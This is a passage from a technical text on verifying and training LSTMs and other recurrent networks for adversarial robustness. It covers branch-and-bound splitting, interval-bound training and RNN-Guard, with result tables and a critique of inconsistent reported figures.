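| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.095 | Proved |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.078 | Not proved, so split again |
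| 1.0 to 1.05 | 0.090 | Proved |
| 1.05 to 1.1 | 0.081 | Proved |

Every allowed x is in one of the three proved ranges, so the network is robust.

Splitting the input works only when very few values can change. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cases. Verifiers therefore usually split quantities inside the network, such as the pre-activation of a gate.

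#### GenBaB

Shi and colleagues built this into α,β-CROWN under the name GenBaB. It keeps a list of unsettled cases. In each round it takes cases from the list, splits one range in each, and calculates a new lower bound on the margin for each half. A half goes back on the list unless its bound is positive. The proof is complete when the list is empty. Their LSTM experiments used a time limit of 300 seconds.

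Each half also adds a constraint, such as z ≥ 0.86. GenBaB includes this constraint in the bound through a Lagrange multiplier, a tunable weight, so the proof can use the fact that some inputs can't occur in that half.

Splitting the range of a cell state tightens the bounds on both the tanh in the current hidden state and the product of the cell state and the forget gate at the next step. GenBaB chooses the split point from a table that it prepares once for each network. Preparing the table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, which averages about 2.5 seconds per input over 300 inputs.

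Calculating a full new bound for every split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates how much each split would help. It recalculates the lines or planes immediately after the candidate neuron, then substitutes the neuron's linear bounds in terms of the input, which it saved during the first pass. It then splits the neuron with the best estimate. To save time, GenBaB doesn't recalculate the ranges of later neurons after each split, so in an LSTM, a split at an early step doesn't narrow the gate ranges at later steps.

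The table shows how many inputs each method proved robust. Each network had 100 test inputs, and the last column gives the number for which PGD found no adversarial example. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | With GenBaB | Survived PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units, ε = 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units, ε = 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
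| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units, ε = 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 rows cover 100 difficult cases, because Shi and colleagues had already removed every image that basic CROWN could prove or PGD could break. These rows therefore don't give the networks' percentage robustness. On MNIST, Prover's 63 matches the figure Ryou and colleagues reported for the same setting with refinement.

Splitting added only two to five proofs per network. The larger improvement, from 63 to 82 on MNIST, came before any splitting. α,β-CROWN also adjusts its planes to suit the final margin, but it bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately. For the product, it mixes two simple planes of the kind described in the section on star sets, so it needs no linear program. The result suggests that tuning the planes well can matter more than having special planes for LSTM products.

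The same method did far better on vision transformers, where splitting raised the number of proofs for one network from 3 to 72. Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference. They found that splitting helped little on some sigmoid networks because the initial bounds on the remaining inputs were too loose. The same may be true of their LSTMs.

### Splitting only the most influential neurons

Lin and Hong choose a few neurons in advance and recalculate everything after each split. In their example, a recurrent network with two steps has two neurons whose ranges include zero, one at each step. The proof fails at first, so they split the first-step neuron's range, −0.04 to 0.09, at zero.

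| Case | Lower bound, true class | Highest upper bound, rivals | Proved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | No |
| Neuron between 0 and 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Neuron between −0.04 and 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 | Yes |

Both cases succeed, so the input is robust, and the verifier never has to split the neuron at the second step.

Lin and Hong rank the neurons by estimating how much each contributes to the true class's score. They use a gradient-based version of SHAP, a method that attributes a network's output to individual quantities. They keep the five highest-ranked neurons whose ranges include zero and split them in time order. The two cases of each split always cover the neuron's whole range, so a poor ranking can waste splits but can't make a proof unsound.

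#### Where to split a smooth gate

Sigmoid and tanh have no natural split point like the zero of a ReLU. For these, Lin and Hong draw the best upper and lower lines on each side of a possible split point p, add the two areas between the lines, and choose the p that gives the smallest total. GenBaB uses the same measure to prepare its table.

For tanh between −1 and 3, the tightest lines enclose an area of about 2.6 without a split. Splitting at zero reduces this to 1.30, almost all of it between 0 and 3, where the curve rises steeply and then levels off. Splitting near 1 reduces the total to 0.39. The best split cannot give a larger area than no split, because splitting at either end of the range leaves the range whole.

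Lin and Hong still consider only neurons whose input ranges include zero, which makes less sense for smooth gates. This rule excludes a tanh with inputs between 0.5 and 3, whose lower linear bound is up to 0.23 below the curve, but includes one with inputs between −0.25 and 0.25, whose bounds are off by only about 0.001. Ranking neurons by this error as well as by their influence would avoid the problem.

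#### Results on LSTMs

Lin and Hong tested small LSTMs on the first 50 MNIST images. For each image, they tried refinement at the first radius where the basic verifier failed. The table gives the number of images refinement recovered out of those on which the basic verifier failed.

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
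| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

With 8 units, refinement recovered 38 of 49 images at two steps but only 15 of 50 at seven. Lin and Hong describe recovery as peaking at two steps, which is true of most of the counts, but the number of failures also rises with the number of steps. The share of failures recovered falls steadily for the two wider networks, from more than 85% at one step to 16% at seven.

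Refinement had to succeed at only one radius to recover an image, so the image's certified radius may have grown by just 0.001, the step size of the search. The basic verifier also used POPQORN's bounds, which are looser than Prover's or DeepPrism's. Some of the recovered images might have been verified without a split if the verifier had used tighter planes.

#### Why the number of cases explodes

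If verification fails on both halves of a split, each half needs another split, so there can be 2ᵏ cases after k rounds. Splitting on five neurons can produce up to 32 cases and require 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits, which is the limit Lin and Hong set. An LSTM with 8 units and seven steps has 224 gate pre-activations, and splitting each of them once could produce 2²²⁴ cases. Branch and bound is practical only when verification succeeds on most cases after a few splits.

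Splitting helps least on long sequences because there is more error to reduce with the same number of splits. With 8 units, five split neurons are 8% of the gate pre-activations over two steps but 2% over seven, and the unsplit gates still add error at every step. Each case also takes longer because the verifier has to recalculate all the steps after the split.

Lin and Hong found the same pattern in plain recurrent networks. On handwriting recorded as 30 to 45 pen movements, refinement recovered at most 3 of 50 samples for tanh networks with 128 units. For sequences of hundreds of steps, more splitting is unlikely to be enough, and changing the planes or the network makes more sense.

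### Training a network that is easier to verify

Retraining is worth considering when there are many inputs for which attacks find no counterexample and refinement gives no proof. The aim is to find weights for which even simple bounds are tight. Retraining produces a different network, so every proof has to be done again.

#### Interval-bound training

Jia and colleagues calculate interval bounds on the scores during training and penalise the worst result that those bounds allow. The training loss for each example is

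(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the true class has a score of 2, with bounds of 1 and 3, and its only rival has a score of 1, with bounds of 0 and 2. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. The worst combination is a score of 1 for the true class and 2 for the rival, which gives ln(1 + e) = 1.31. With κ = 0.8, the combined loss is 1.11. Training can reduce it by improving the prediction or by making the intervals narrower.

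If training uses the full perturbation set from the start, the intervals may be too wide for the network to learn well. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with no perturbation and enlarge the set gradually. On film reviews, using the full set throughout reduced the LSTM's certified accuracy on the development data from 62.5% to 43.7%.

They also built a small test of memory. The network takes between 3 and 10 words as input and has to predict whether the first and last are the same. An attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. To be provably correct, the LSTM has to retain the first word through as many as eight arbitrary words, and the interval bounds must show that none of them affects the answer.

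After interval-bound training on 4,000 examples, the verifier proved all 1,000 test examples robust. Intervals can therefore work across several LSTM steps if the network is trained for them. But this simple task needed 300 hidden units and a careful schedule of 50 rounds of ordinary training, 50 with a gradually increasing perturbation and κ, and 17 at full strength. Without the initial ordinary training, the network got stuck in a poor solution.

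The results on real film reviews were more modest. Each word could change to any of its allowed substitutes, and the LSTM processed the review in both directions.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With randomly altered examples | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Interval-bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |

After interval-bound training, only 1.7% of the reviews were undecided. The LSTM's certified accuracy was still lower than the 68.9% of a much simpler model that averages the word vectors and ignores their order. Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's long chain of calculations loosens the intervals.

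Training of this kind can also make proofs much faster than attacks, in which case the proof should come first, the reverse of the usual order. For a convolutional network trained with intervals, checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

#### Insertions and deletions

Boxes around word vectors can't represent the deletion or insertion of a word, because it moves every later word to a different step. ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification) covers a wider set of changes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes it as a method for recurrent networks that builds its perturbation set from programmable string transformations.

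Recursion is useful here because the number of altered texts grows quickly with the number of deletions. A 200-word review with up to three deletions has about 1.3 million versions. A recursive verifier can cover them with about 800 boxes, one for each combination of position in the review and number of deletions so far. Each box contains every state the LSTM could have reached at that point. The boxes may be loose because each covers many texts, so training the network to keep them small would help too.

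#### RNN-Guard

RNN-Guard trains with tighter bounds than plain intervals provide. Zhang and colleagues represent each set of values as the overlap of a zonotope and a box. The box cuts off some values that the zonotope includes unnecessarily. Their method allows every word vector in a text to change at once. Earlier training methods based on POPQORN and Cert-RNN allowed only one word vector to change, and the resulting LSTMs had almost no certified accuracy when every word vector could change.

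The table compares ordinary training with RNN-Guard for LSTMs with 32 units at a radius of 0.03.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per training round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 75.24% → 73.94% | 0.41% → 65.29% | 9.4 s → 3,487 s |
| Yelp reviews | 79.83% → 72.39% | 0.00% → 66.39% | 140 s → 45,926 s |

Ordinary accuracy falls by 1.3 percentage points on film reviews and 7.4 on Yelp. Jia and colleagues report a drop from 89% to 81% for their convolutional network. RNN-Guard's training time is a bigger obstacle. One round on Yelp took almost 13 hours, more than 300 times as long as ordinary training, whereas interval-bound training took two to four times as long.

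These tasks have two classes. If the classes are equally common, a network that always gives the same answer reaches 50%, so 65% is less impressive than it looks next to 0.41%.

The certified figures also conflict with another experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on the trained networks, which searches for an effective combination of attack algorithms and settings. The share of inputs that survive an attack can't be smaller than the share proved robust, but it was smaller for all eight RNN-Guard networks tested, including the three in the table.

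| Network and task | Proved robust | Survived the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, 32 units, film reviews | 65.29% | 56.80% |
| LSTM, 64 units, film reviews | 63.85% | 55.89% |
| Plain recurrent network, 32 units, toxic comments | 76.41% | 36.56% |

Either some of the proofs are wrong or the attack changed the inputs by more than the proofs allow. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing attack tool to their text data, so the attack may have used a different limit. The paper's formula for the box around tanh would cause errors if the code followed it literally, because the formula uses the limits on the input without applying tanh to them. For inputs between 1 and 2, the printed box runs from 1 to 2, while tanh stays between 0.76 and 0.96. The formula may only be a misprint. Measuring the largest change the attack made to any proved input would distinguish the two explanations.
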